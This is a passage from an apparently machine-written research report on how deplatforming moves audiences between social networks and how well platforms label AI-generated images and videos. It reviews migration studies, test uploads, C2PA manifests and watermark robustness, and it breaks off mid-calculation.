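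Trump's removal from Twitter, three days before Parler went offline, tests how general users react to losing one very prominent account. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) analyses the desktop browsing records of 12,400 American Twitter users from 1 January to 18 February 2021. It excludes 6 and 7 January because the Capitol riot had distorted people's habits. Very few of these users can have lost their own accounts, since Twitter suspended only about 0.23 percent of active link-sharing accounts in January.

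Twitter use did not change immediately but declined slightly afterwards. Visits to 28 alternative sites, including social networks such as Gab and news sites such as Breitbart, rose by about 6 percent and then tapered off. People who started using the alternative sites generally did not cut back on Twitter. Wei and Yang conclude that leaving one service and taking up another are distinct processes that researchers should measure separately.

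The effect also differed by political leaning. Among people who had read at least one page from a right-leaning news outlet, the number of daily users of alternative social networks rose by 8.9 percent, and among those who had read ten or more pages it rose by 12.3 percent. None of these networks was among the 30 fastest-growing sites for readers of left-leaning news. Surprisingly, readers of right-leaning news visited alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times less than before. Wei and Yang think this may be because Twitter's purge had reduced the number of links to those sites.

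These records leave out phones, which matters for services that people mainly use as apps. Parler also closed within days of Trump's ban, so the rise in visits to alternative sites may include Parler users looking for a replacement. Wei and Yang ran several checks against other events, including a comparison with YouTube users in the few days before YouTube also banned Trump, and got similar results. Still, the effect of Parler's shutdown would be hard to remove entirely from data on visits to Gab and Rumble.

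Buntain and colleagues studied the same weeks using public posts and Google searches. They describe the changes but do not claim to have isolated the effect of the bans. Google Trends scores each search term relative to its own peak, set at 100. Gab's score rose from 3 in December 2020 to 100 in January, then fell to 6 by April. Parler's score also peaked in January but had dropped to 1 by April. Telegram kept more of its gain, scoring 37 in April compared with 28 the previous October, and links to Telegram on Twitter kept growing for months.

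The researchers obtained their Facebook data through CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that did not cover private groups or accounts Facebook had already removed. People about to lose their accounts were among the most likely to tell their followers where to find them next, so the data probably undercount these announcements.

*The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) examines Gettr, a Twitter-like network founded in July 2021 that attracted banned users. The study collected nearly everything posted there up to May 2022, about 15 million posts from 785,360 accounts. It compared 454 verified users whose Twitter accounts were suspended with 1,588 verified users who could still use Twitter. On an average day, 53 percent of the banned users were active on Gettr, against 10 percent of those who still had Twitter. The second group mostly stayed on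 Twitter, where 69 percent of them were active on an average day.

The podcaster Joe Rogan opened a Gettr account on 2 January 2022 in protest at Twitter's suspension of the US congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, and many of his supporters followed him. He left ten days later, after criticising Gettr's policies. Half of the ordinary users who joined that month stopped posting within 68 days, compared with 216 days for those who had joined in July 2021. Some longer-standing users left around the same time, but banned users who had joined in July did not leave any faster.

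The Gettr data cover only people who post, so the finding that banned users were five times as active is little evidence of the size of their audience. The researchers also identified banned users by looking for a suspended Twitter account with the same username, which misses anyone who chose a new name. According to the study's preprint, *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), they collected the Twitter data in September and October 2022, before Musk's amnesty for suspended accounts. It would be useful to know how many of the 454 kept using Gettr once they could return to Twitter. The behaviour of users who already had a choice suggests that many would not.

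Migration by choice can be much larger. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) tracked 276,431 academics on X, formerly Twitter, and found that one in five had joined Bluesky, a rival network. Most of the movement was explained by simple contagion, in which a single contact's move can be enough to prompt another person's. People comparatively rarely waited for several contacts to go first. Users who rebuilt their old network as soon as they arrived on Bluesky also stayed longer. A ban usually removes one account and leaves the follower's friends behind, which may be one reason so few followers go. However, academics are an unusual population, and joining Bluesky does not mean giving up X.

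### Attention to a person and activity on a service

The two studies led by Horta Ribeiro measured different things, so their results are compatible. The influencer study measured the whole public's interest in one person, and found that bans cut searches for influencers by more than half. The Parler study measured how often a small group of committed users visited any fringe service, and found that they were as active on such services after Parler closed as before. When a platform bans a broadcaster, hundreds of thousands of people who only came across the broadcaster's posts in their feeds may stop seeing them, while a few thousand fans move to Gab and use it every day. Searches for the broadcaster then fall sharply, and Gab's traffic goes up.

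Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain the contrast in much the same way in the influencer study. They distinguish coincidental attention, which people give to whatever a mainstream platform shows them, from deliberate attention, which people make an effort to give. They conjecture that bans mostly reduce the coincidental kind. Neither study tests this directly, but other findings are consistent with it. On Facebook, the people who had seen least of the hate organisations changed their habits most readily, while the most exposed quarter at first resisted. On desktop computers, the heaviest readers of right-leaning news moved most towards alternative networks after Trump's ban.

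How much of an audience moves also depends on whether a platform removes one account or a host takes down the whole site. Someone who followed a banned YouTuber still has the rest of YouTube to stay for. Parler's users lost their contacts, their feed and the site itself on the same day, and several similar services were ready to take them. The Gettr results fit this explanation, since users who could still use Twitter spent most of their time there.

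The casual audience is by far the larger, and most of it stays on platforms that could show a label. The committed audience is small but active, and a labelling scheme may not reach it. In Nielsen's data, Parler at its January 2021 peak reached about 1 percent of desktop users and 3.5 percent of mobile users on a given day. A small committed audience can still matter a good deal if its members become more extreme or bring material back to the large platforms.

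### From banned accounts to synthetic media

These studies measured searches, visits, posts and views without distinguishing AI-generated material from the rest, so applying their results to unlabelled fakes requires some further assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that fakes depend on particular accounts, as an influencer's videos do. An influencer's audience knows the influencer by name, but plenty of fakes start with accounts that hardly anyone follows and spread because strangers forward them. The picture of the burning station could reach a million people without any of them knowing who posted it first. Removing that person's account would do little, because the picture can spread without an audience following the person to another platform. The studies of bans are more relevant to the well-known accounts that share such pictures.

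We also have to assume that labels drive away fewer people than bans do. This seems reasonable, because a label leaves the account and its audience in place, and even the loss of the president's account raised visits to alternative sites by only about 6 percent for a time. The people who post fakes may react more strongly than their viewers. If a label reduces their reach or advertising income, they have a reason to post somewhere that doesn't label. But the BitChute figures suggest they would probably lose most of their audience by moving, so they also have a reason to stay and remove the marks instead.

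The evidence is also mostly American, and much of it concerns the far right before 2023. Since then Musk has reinstated many suspended accounts, so some people who once had to leave Twitter to find an audience no longer need to. In countries where people already get much of their news from Telegram, a fake posted there can reach them without anyone switching platforms, so the share of followers who move after an American ban is a very poor guide to the size of that audience.

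Finally, the number of viewers has to be a reasonable measure of harm. It often is for a political hoax, which works by reaching many people. But a criminal with a cloned voice needs to reach only one relative, and a fake nude of a pupil can cause serious harm in a group chat of thirty classmates, none of whom followed a banned account to another platform.

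## What happens on the other platforms, and what comes back

Few followers leave a large platform after a ban, but those who do often go to services where nobody labels what they see. They could have an outsized effect if they become more extreme there or bring material back to the platforms they left.

### Activity and toxicity after a move

Ali and colleagues followed people who joined Gab after Twitter or Reddit suspended them. According to *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, they found that these people became more active and posted more toxic content. But people who join Gab after a suspension were probably among the most committed to begin with.

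Researchers often measure toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to drive others out of a discussion by being rude or disrespectful. The score does not depend on whether the comment is true or whether AI made the attached picture.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved in February 2020 after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. Reddit banned the other, r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, in November 2017. Between the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after it, daily posts fell by 55 percent in the Trump community and by 73 percent in the incel one, and fewer newcomers joined either.

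The people who remained posted more on average, mainly because the busiest members were the most likely to move. The researchers matched 8,651 members of the Trump community by username and found that the typical one posted a little over half as much on the new site as on Reddit, so the higher average isn't good evidence that the remaining members became more fervent.

The Trump community's language got harsher. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and "leftists", the share that Perspective rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42 percent increase. The incel community showed no significant change. Even in the Trump community, the number of toxic posts probably fell. If posts about these targets fell to 45 percent of their earlier number, as posts overall did, the number of toxic ones fell to about 64 percent (0.45 × 1.42).

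Monti and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the messages that most members of a banned QAnon community wrote on Reddit were toxic, compared with almost 40 percent on Voat. On Gettr, by contrast, users banned from Twitter were no more toxic than verified users who still had Twitter accounts, and neither group grew much more toxic over time. The verified users were more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr, with median scores of 0.09 and 0.04. The researchers suggest this is because they had political opponents to abuse on Twitter, while nearly everyone on Gettr agreed with them.

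*No Easy Way Out* (2023), which examines attempts to shut down an extremist forum, reviews this research and concludes that bans have often made hate groups more extreme. That seems right for some groups, but they were usually smaller after the bans. The connection to synthetic media is indirect. An angrier audience may be more willing to believe and share a fake about its enemies, but these studies didn't test that.

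### People who use both

People who join a low-moderation platform but keep posting on the large one are the most likely to carry content back. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, studied members of r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a trans-exclusionary feminist forum. After Reddit acted against these communities, 1,478 members posted both on Reddit and on their community's new site under the same username. That was at least 9 percent of the members still posting on Reddit, since the count missed anyone who had changed usernames.

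The researchers paired each of these people with a member who posted only on Reddit and had behaved similarly before the ban. They compared how the two groups' language on Reddit changed over 18 weeks. The toxicity of both groups' language increased, but it increased more among the people who used both sites. The net increase was 23 percent for r/The_Donald, 41 percent for r/GenderCritical and 20 percent for r/Incels.

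Resentment is another possible explanation. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that, of 13,963 people who stayed on Reddit after it closed many communities at once, a minority became much more toxic. Someone furious about a ban might both join the new site and become ruder on Reddit, even if the new site has no influence on them. Matching people on their behaviour before the ban can't rule this out. The timing favours Russo and colleagues' explanation, though. Most people active on both sites first posted on the new one between 8 and 12 weeks after the ban, and the gap between the groups began to widen faster at about the same time. The result for r/Incels is weaker, because a second analysis of how the groups diverged over time found no effect on its members' toxicity.

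This shows that people can bring behavior back from other platforms, but not whether they also bring back images. The best estimates of that predate generative AI.

### Links and images that cross over

Zannettou and colleagues tried to estimate how much of what appeared on Twitter had come from 4chan and Reddit. They concentrated on /pol/, a political board on 4chan where users post anonymously and threads soon disappear. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Counting which site posted something first would not be enough, because two people can find the same article independently.

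In the model, each community has a background rate at which its members would post a given link anyway. Every earlier post of that link, in any of the communities, adds a boost that fades:

rate in community *k* at time *t* = background rate of *k* + sum over earlier posts of *W* × *G*(*t* − *s*)

Here *s* is the time of the earlier post, *W* is the number of extra posts in *k* that one post in the earlier community is expected to cause, and *G* describes how those extra posts are spread over time. The researchers don't observe who copied whom, so they look for the values of *W* and *G* that best explain the order and spacing of the posts.

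*The Web Centipede* (2017) applied this to links to news sites. On average, a post on /pol/ linking to an "alternative" site such as Infowars led to about 0.064 extra tweets of the same link. The 7,322 such posts account for roughly 470 of the 23,172 tweets in the sample, or 2 percent. Adding r/The_Donald brings the share to more than 4.5 percent. The two communities account for about 6 percent of tweets linking to mainstream news sites. Twitter was the largest single influence on most of the other communities.

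These percentages apply only to links that appeared on Twitter, on /pol/ and in at least one of six Reddit communities. About 82 percent of the alternative links appeared on only one platform, so the sample leaves out most of the links people shared. The model also assumes a constant background rate, so outside events can distort its estimates. If a television host mentions an article, it may appear on /pol/ five minutes later and on Twitter ten minutes later, and the model will tend to attribute the tweets partly to /pol/.

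The same group studied images in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018). They used fingerprints to cluster near-identical pictures, then followed each cluster across the sites. They estimated that /pol/ was the original source of 6.3 percent of political meme posts on Twitter and 2.5 percent of other meme posts there. Gab's share was below 0.2 percent in both cases. Because the researchers started from pictures that had appeared on /pol/, r/The_Donald or Gab, these figures overstate the influence of those communities on Twitter's memes as a whole.

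Some communities spread their memes far more efficiently than others. By the model's estimate, every 100 meme posts on /pol/ led to about 4 posts elsewhere. For r/The_Donald, the most efficient community, the figure was 46. It was then part of Reddit, a large platform that could in principle have labelled its posts.

*A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes* (Morina and Bernstein, 2022) covered a much wider set of sites. The researchers crawled public, English-speaking communities that mainly post memes, tracked 906,481 new images over a month, and ranked the communities by how central they were in the web's network of links. Memes that originated in the top tenth accounted for 62 percent of the times a meme spread from one community to another. Memes from obscure communities were less likely to spread, but those that did went further. The crawl didn't cover private groups,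 but the researchers' tests found that the result would hold even with a large number of memes from unseen communities.

Findings about memes may not apply to a fake air strike, and the web has changed since these studies. Still, they suggest that low-moderation platforms supply a minority of what circulates on large ones, and a larger minority when the subject is politics. They also show that outsiders can follow altered copies of an image across several platforms using fingerprints alone, without the platforms' cooperation.

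### Cases from 2026

Recent fakes with a fully recorded route are hard to find. Fact-checkers usually start with the viral copy and work backwards, and some earlier copies may be in private groups. In *TeleTwin* (2026), researchers who study Telegram during crises call it a key venue for state-aligned messaging. They also note that studies of real channels can't establish with certainty which ones are coordinated. Published accounts therefore tend to cover only one end of a route.

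The website gen-ai.news (2026), in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, reports research by NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. In August, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated fake videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender, and the clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. Viewers on Telegram could have learned of a mark only by checking the file themselves. If someone had then posted a clip on a participating platform, that platform would have been the first with a chance to read a mark, provided that the tool had left one and it had survived.

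In October 2026 an account on X posted a video of a huge wave swallowing a ship. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced copies back to March, and those earlier copies were labelled as AI-generated. A detection tool identified ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2 as the probable source, but nobody knows who created the clip. The labels had been public for about seven months, yet the video appeared on X without them. X could have checked for a watermark at upload, or compared the clip's fingerprint with those of the labelled copies if anyone had stored those fingerprints in a database.

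In August, Lead Stories examined a video of a sobbing Ukrainian conscript that an X account had presented as real. The video had been online since 2025, and its maker had probably used the likeness of a streamer based in Russia. Here too, X could have checked the clip for a surviving mark or compared it with the old copies.

Neither case shows that the fake began spreading on a low-moderation platform. In both, a fake that was already months old reached a new audience on a large network, which had enough time and information to recognise it.

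### Large platforms that moderate less

Audiences can also lose moderation without changing platforms. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. Until then, independent fact-checkers could rate a post as false, and Facebook and Instagram would show it to fewer people. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system borrowed from X in which volunteers propose notes, and a note appears only if users who usually disagree find it helpful.

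Meta's AI labels are separate from its fact-checking and remain in place. But fact-checkers could flag fakes that carried no mark, so the change removed a backstop for the pictures that marking misses. Volunteers can do some of this work. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) uses their notes on X to identify misleading posts made with AI, though this method can find only posts that have notes. It is difficult to tell how much Meta's change, or X's reinstatement of suspended accounts, increased views of unlabelled fakes, because the volume of synthetic media was growing rapidly at the same time.

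*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the policies of 40 popular social platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds said explicitly how they handled AI-generated content. The rest, including Bluesky, had no specific rules and relied on their general ones.

Bluesky matters here because, as the study of academics showed, people have chosen to move there from X. It had nearly 40 million users by 2026, and it does moderate content. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the labels that Bluesky's default service put on 10.6 million posts in 2025, most of them for sexual content. The researchers checked 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with 84 percent of the labels. In 1,000 random posts, the service had labelled only 22 percent of those they considered harmful. The second figure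 depends heavily on the researchers' standards, since they alone judged what was harmful.

Bluesky also lets anyone run a labelling service, whose labels appear to users who subscribe to it. An outside group could test pictures for watermarks and label them without waiting for Bluesky to act. Few users may subscribe, but Telegram and Instagram offer no equivalent. People who move to Bluesky may leave a platform that labels some AI content for one that doesn't, but where labels would be easier to add.

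### Where most unlabelled viewing happens

The best recent evidence on fakes in ordinary circulation is *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), which examined 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. People had seen the fact-checked content tens of millions of times. The researchers found fakes on every large platform they checked, with more items on Facebook and the more viral ones on X. In more than half of the 112 cases, the fake misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, often by imitating their faces or voices.

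The sample is not random, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking. This favours items that many people have already seen in public, and Full Fact would rarely come across a fake that stayed in a private group. It confirmed that AI was involved in only 33 of the cases and called it almost certain in 13 more. Even so, tens of millions of views is a large figure for 112 items.

Large platforms also differ in how much synthetic imagery they show. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found significantly less of it in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's, possibly because such material suits TikTok's short videos and makes more money there. A scheme that worked well on Instagram could therefore miss much of the synthetic imagery people see.

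Suppose low-moderation platforms account for 5 percent of all views of synthetic media and label none of it, while large platforms, including X, account for the other 95 percent. The large platforms would then host most of the unlabelled views if they failed to label more than 1 in 19 of their own views. If the low-moderation share were 20 percent, the threshold would be 1 in 4. Low-moderation platforms would therefore host most of the unlabelled views only if the large ones labelled synthetic media very reliably, and Instagram's apparent failure to read manifests suggests that they don't.

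In the United States and Britain, then, most views of unlabelled synthetic posts probably happen on large platforms. The real shares are unknown because nobody outside the companies can count these views, and the companies can count only the ones they detect. View counts on public Telegram channels leave out private groups, but Facebook has private groups too, so data are missing for both platforms. The estimate could easily be wrong for Ukraine, Russia or any other country where many people get their news from Telegram first.

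## How well the participating platforms label

The large platforms will host most unlabelled synthetic posts unless they label nearly all the synthetic media they carry. Outsiders can test how much they label by posting AI-generated images and videos and checking which ones get a label. These tests overstate how well the platforms label, because testers use popular tools, leave the tools' marks intact and want the label to appear, while someone spreading a fake may do none of this. The results are therefore roughly an upper limit on what labelling achieves at present.

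### Test uploads

Indicator published the first large test of this kind in October 2025. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33 percent). Pinterest did best, labelling 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings but described labelling as a work in progress.

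A smaller test from the same month had a worse result. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only one of the five platforms that did not improve.

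IPTC's summary of the results suggests that the two platforms with the best scores each recognised pictures from two of the three companies' tools and missed the third's. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's output but not Google's. Whether a viewer saw a label therefore depended heavily on which company's tool had made the picture, so a score of 67 percent does not mean that each picture had a two-in-three chance of being labelled.

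The latest test covers more tools but far fewer files. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked each of ten AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down the street. Three tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. On 21 September they posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17.

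Instagram had gone from worst to best at labelling in six months. It labelled all eleven files whose manifests C2PA's public checking tool could verify, so it no longer seems to ignore manifests. The picture of the burning station would now probably get a label if someone posted it there straight from ChatGPT.

TikTok and X each labelled seven of the eleven files with manifests. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files. X labelled those but missed the ones from Adobe and from CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although in March it had labelled everything from OpenAI's models. With so few files, one more label would raise Instagram's score by six percentage points, so the ranking of the platforms is not very reliable. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because the files all came from well-known tools and still had their manifests.

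### Posts already in circulation

Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied other people's posts. In late August they searched the same four platforms for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "police" and "storm", and for five words about AI, and found 10,722 posts. At least two people then judged by eye each post in a random sample of 500.

The 400 posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated images that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43, or 33 percent, carried a platform's AI label. Creators may have added some of those labels themselves, as they did with about 40 percent of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok in the larger sample. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

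The numbers for each platform are too small to compare. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Nobody knows how many of those had labels.

Platforms labelled 61 percent of the test uploads but only a third of the risky deepfakes already in circulation. Some people who posted the deepfakes may have used tools that add no marks, removed the marks, or reposted copies that had already lost them. The study cannot separate these explanations. It found that platforms labelled synthetic posts more often when the posts were found by searching for AI-related words, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" under a video do not want to hide that it was made with AI.

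Even at the better of these rates, most unlabelled views of synthetic media are on the large platforms. For example, low-moderation platforms might account for 20 of every 100 views and label nothing. If the large platforms label 61 percent of their 80 views, they account for 31 of the 51 unlabelled views. If they label only a third, they account for about 53 of 73. This calculation is rough because the rates come from counts of posts rather than views, but the conclusion does not depend on the low-moderation share being tiny.

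Other researchers have found similar gaps. AI Forensics, a research group that audits platforms, reported in 2025 that TikTok labelled about half of the synthetic imagery in its top search results. Instagram labelled three of 13 synthetic posts, a small sample.

Advertising looks much worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 established brands. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it. The company has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its software must sometimes be wrong. But even if half of the flags were mistaken and both disclosures were among the correct ones, the disclosure rate among correctly flagged files would be about 1 in 850.

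### Why labels go missing

A label can fail at several points between the generator and the viewer, and the tests caught failures at each of them.

An AI generator may not attach the signal that platforms look for. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in Indicator's March test its AI tool attached no Content Credentials to its images and videos. In September its image still carried only ordinary, unsigned metadata. The two files from Luma, a smaller AI company, had a visible watermark but no provenance record that software could read. Watermarks also differ between companies. OpenAI and Google share SynthID, but EBU Spotlight (2026), a service for journalists from the European Broadcasting Union, notes that Meta uses its own, Content Seal. A platform would need several decoders to read them all.

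The signal can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video on a laptop and then uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on, as did cropping it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a Sora video kept its credentials when the user clicked the download button but lost them when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as". An ordinary user has no reason to know the difference. Indicator found in March that the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

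A platform that receives the signal may still miss it by checking the wrong place. IPTC's metadata standard has a field called Digital Source Type, in which a generator can state that AI made the picture. OpenAI and Google write this statement inside the manifest, while Meta writes it outside, in the plain photo metadata. According to IPTC, in March LinkedIn checked only the manifest and Instagram only the plain metadata, so each missed statements stored in the other place. Pinterest checked both, but could not interpret the more complex form that Google used. IPTC advises every generator to write the statement in both places.

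Validators, the programs that check manifests, can also give different results for a manifest they have found. Golaszewski and colleagues ran images through several widely used validators and found that one could accept an image that another rejected. Two tools could also give conflicting answers about whether AI had made the same image.

Finally, a platform may read the signal but not show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Some of the labels that platforms do add are hard to find. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all of TikTok's and X's AI labels were directly visible, but only 82 percent of YouTube's and 60 percent of Instagram's were. The rest were in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to reach.

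Platforms usually delete the provenance data. None of the eight platforms in The Washington Post's test kept the manifest on the video. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads in September, most of the original signals were gone, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools can detect. A platform may label a video as synthetic, but anyone who saves the video and sends it to a Telegram channel passes on a file without its manifest. TikTok is a partial exception because it consistently wrote its own AI label into the files that users download, both as metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so only for some posts, and Instagram and X did not. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms check and display manifests by default and let users download the full record. California will require large platforms to do part of this from 2027.

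Some of these problems are easy to solve. Reading one more metadata field requires no new research, and Instagram's improvement suggests how much a platform can change within months. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the engineers for the job and "simply need the will to prioritize it". He seems right about files that arrive with their marks intact.

Platforms are less to blame for missing labels on files that arrive without marks, because they have to judge from the content itself and will sometimes label real work as synthetic. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and its share of labelled posts rose sharply in the following months. That system may explain how YouTube caught Luma's video, which had no machine-readable mark. But YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes creators who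 deliberately avoid AI and still find AI labels on their posts. YouTube lets creators remove labels that come from its own detector, but not labels based on firmer evidence such as a manifest. This protects people from false labels, though it presumably also lets a faker remove a correct one.

Mantzarlis thinks platforms have accepted a low detection rate for content from other companies' tools and left disclosure to their users. This is a reasonable choice for a company that fears complaints about false labels more than complaints about missing ones. It also means that some of the shortfall in labeling is deliberate, and better metadata will not fix that part.

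### Who has joined, and what they count

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. According to C2PA's announcements, Twitter joined that May, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee, which guides the technical work, during 2024. Twitter's membership ended after Elon Musk bought the company. TikTok, already an ordinary member, joined the steering committee in July 2026.

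The owners of YouTube, LinkedIn, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok all have a say in writing the standard. Pinterest has said it will use the standard to label images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with it when The Washington Post checked in 2025.

A seat on C2PA's steering committee doesn't guarantee that a platform will label content reliably. Two months after TikTok joined the committee, it failed to label either of OpenAI's files in the September test, even though both carried valid manifests. X, which had left the coalition, labelled both. Joining does seem to help over a longer period, since platforms that belong to C2PA or have promised to use its standard have mostly improved between tests, although X has improved too.

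The companies prefer to publish totals. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. This total doesn't show what share of synthetic posts TikTok catches, because nobody has counted the ones it missed. If TikTok labelled 59 percent of its synthetic posts, as in the September test, about 2 billion went without a label. If it labelled a third, about 6 billion did. The total also combines labels applied by TikTok's software with labels added by creators, so it would rise if more creators disclosed their use of AI, even if TikTok's detection stayed the same.

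The European Union requires large platforms to file their moderation decisions in a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions on the four platforms they studied.

Adoption is also growing among publishers, from almost nothing. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found manifests in 0.09 percent of the images it sampled in May 2026 and 0.22 percent at the start of July. The July figure is 15 of 6,845 images, so a single publisher turning on the feature could account for much of the growth.

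### Platforms that have made no promise

Gao and colleagues found that 18 of the 40 popular platforms they studied had policies for disclosing or labelling AI content. Their list included X, but not Telegram, WhatsApp, Signal, Discord, Rumble, Truth Social, Gab or 4chan. Researchers have mostly tested the companies that made promises, so these eight services remain almost unexamined.

X is the exception. It doesn't say how it detects AI content, but Roboin noticed in March that the internal name of its "AI-generated content detected" notice contains the letters C2PA. In that blog's small test, X labelled an image from ChatGPT but not one from Gemini or Grok. By September, X was labelling files from all three. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, it labelled seven files, all with manifests, and none of the six files without one. This is good evidence that X now reads manifests from some tools,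 though it is unclear why it skips others.

X therefore labeled files with manifests as well as TikTok did, despite moderating less. It does not generally require people to label their own AI posts, except for the war videos covered by its payment policy. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' larger sample, 5 percent of posts on X had an AI label, compared with 21 percent on TikTok, but the gap may partly reflect how much synthetic media the searches found on each platform.

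The available evidence on the messaging apps is about ordinary photo metadata. *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?*, an online guide, says that Telegram removes no metadata. TraceMute, which makes a tool for cleaning metadata from photos, says that Telegram usually removes it from pictures sent in the ordinary way but preserves it in those sent as files. TraceMute's account fits WITNESS's explanation of how the app compresses photos. The two guides also disagree about Discord, and neither tested a manifest.

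WhatsApp has begun to show labels for AI content. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* describes a notice that channel administrators can add to their own posts, and that some countries now require by law. Its *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* suggests that administrators elsewhere may not have the option yet. There is no sign that WhatsApp checks the file itself.

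| Platform | Reads provenance signals? | Keeps manifests in the file? | Shows an AI label? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Apparently, manifests from some tools | Mostly not | Yes, automatically or when the poster adds one | Tests by Rijsbosch and colleagues and Roboin; X does not document its method |
| Telegram | No test found | Should do if sent as a file; probably not if sent as a photo | No test found | Guides to ordinary metadata, including WITNESS and Bellingcat |
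| WhatsApp | No test found | Should do if sent as a file; probably not if sent as a photo | Only when a channel administrator adds one, in a gradual rollout | WABetaInfo on labels; TraceMute on ordinary metadata |
| Signal | No test found | Probably not | No test found | Both metadata guides say it strips photo metadata |
| Discord | No test found | Unclear | No test found | The metadata guides disagree |
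| Rumble, Truth Social, Gab and 4chan | No test found | No test found | No test found | None |

"No test found" means no published result exists, so some of these services may do more than anyone has noticed. Someone could check by posting the 17 files from the September test on each service, looking for labels, and downloading the files again to see what provenance information was left. This would take an afternoon for public channels and boards.

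Because Signal and WhatsApp encrypt private messages, the companies cannot see what the messages contain, and any check for marks would have to run on the sender's or recipient's phone. A company could build such a check without reading anyone's messages, but there is no evidence that either has done so.

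## Whether marks survive platforms that do nothing to keep them

Gab, 4chan and the other untested services may never look for a mark. But if a mark remains in the file, someone who finds a picture there, or a large network that later receives a copy, can still learn where it came from. Everyday handling almost always destroys manifests but destroys watermarks much less often. People who try to remove either one usually succeed.

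Even if a platform copied a picture's manifest into the re-encoded file, the hash would no longer match, and the check would fail although the two pictures looked identical. To keep the record unbroken, the platform would have to add its own signed entry recording the re-encoding. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this, but a service with no interest in provenance won't.

A watermark stays with a picture because it is part of the image data, but compression can damage it. To save space, compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, and a watermark is that kind of detail. Whether the watermark can still be detected depends on how much damage the decoder can tolerate.

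### When a damaged watermark still counts

Many watermarks carry a short message in bits. The decoder reads a message from any image, marked or not, and counts how many bits match the expected message. *FreqMark* (2024) describes one such watermark and works through the case of a 48-bit message.

Suppose the decoder reports a watermark when at least 41 of the 48 bits match. If the image has no watermark, each bit should match by luck half the time, like a coin flip. The chance of at least 41 matches is the number of ways to get 41, 42 and so on up to 48, divided by the number of possible messages:

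[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

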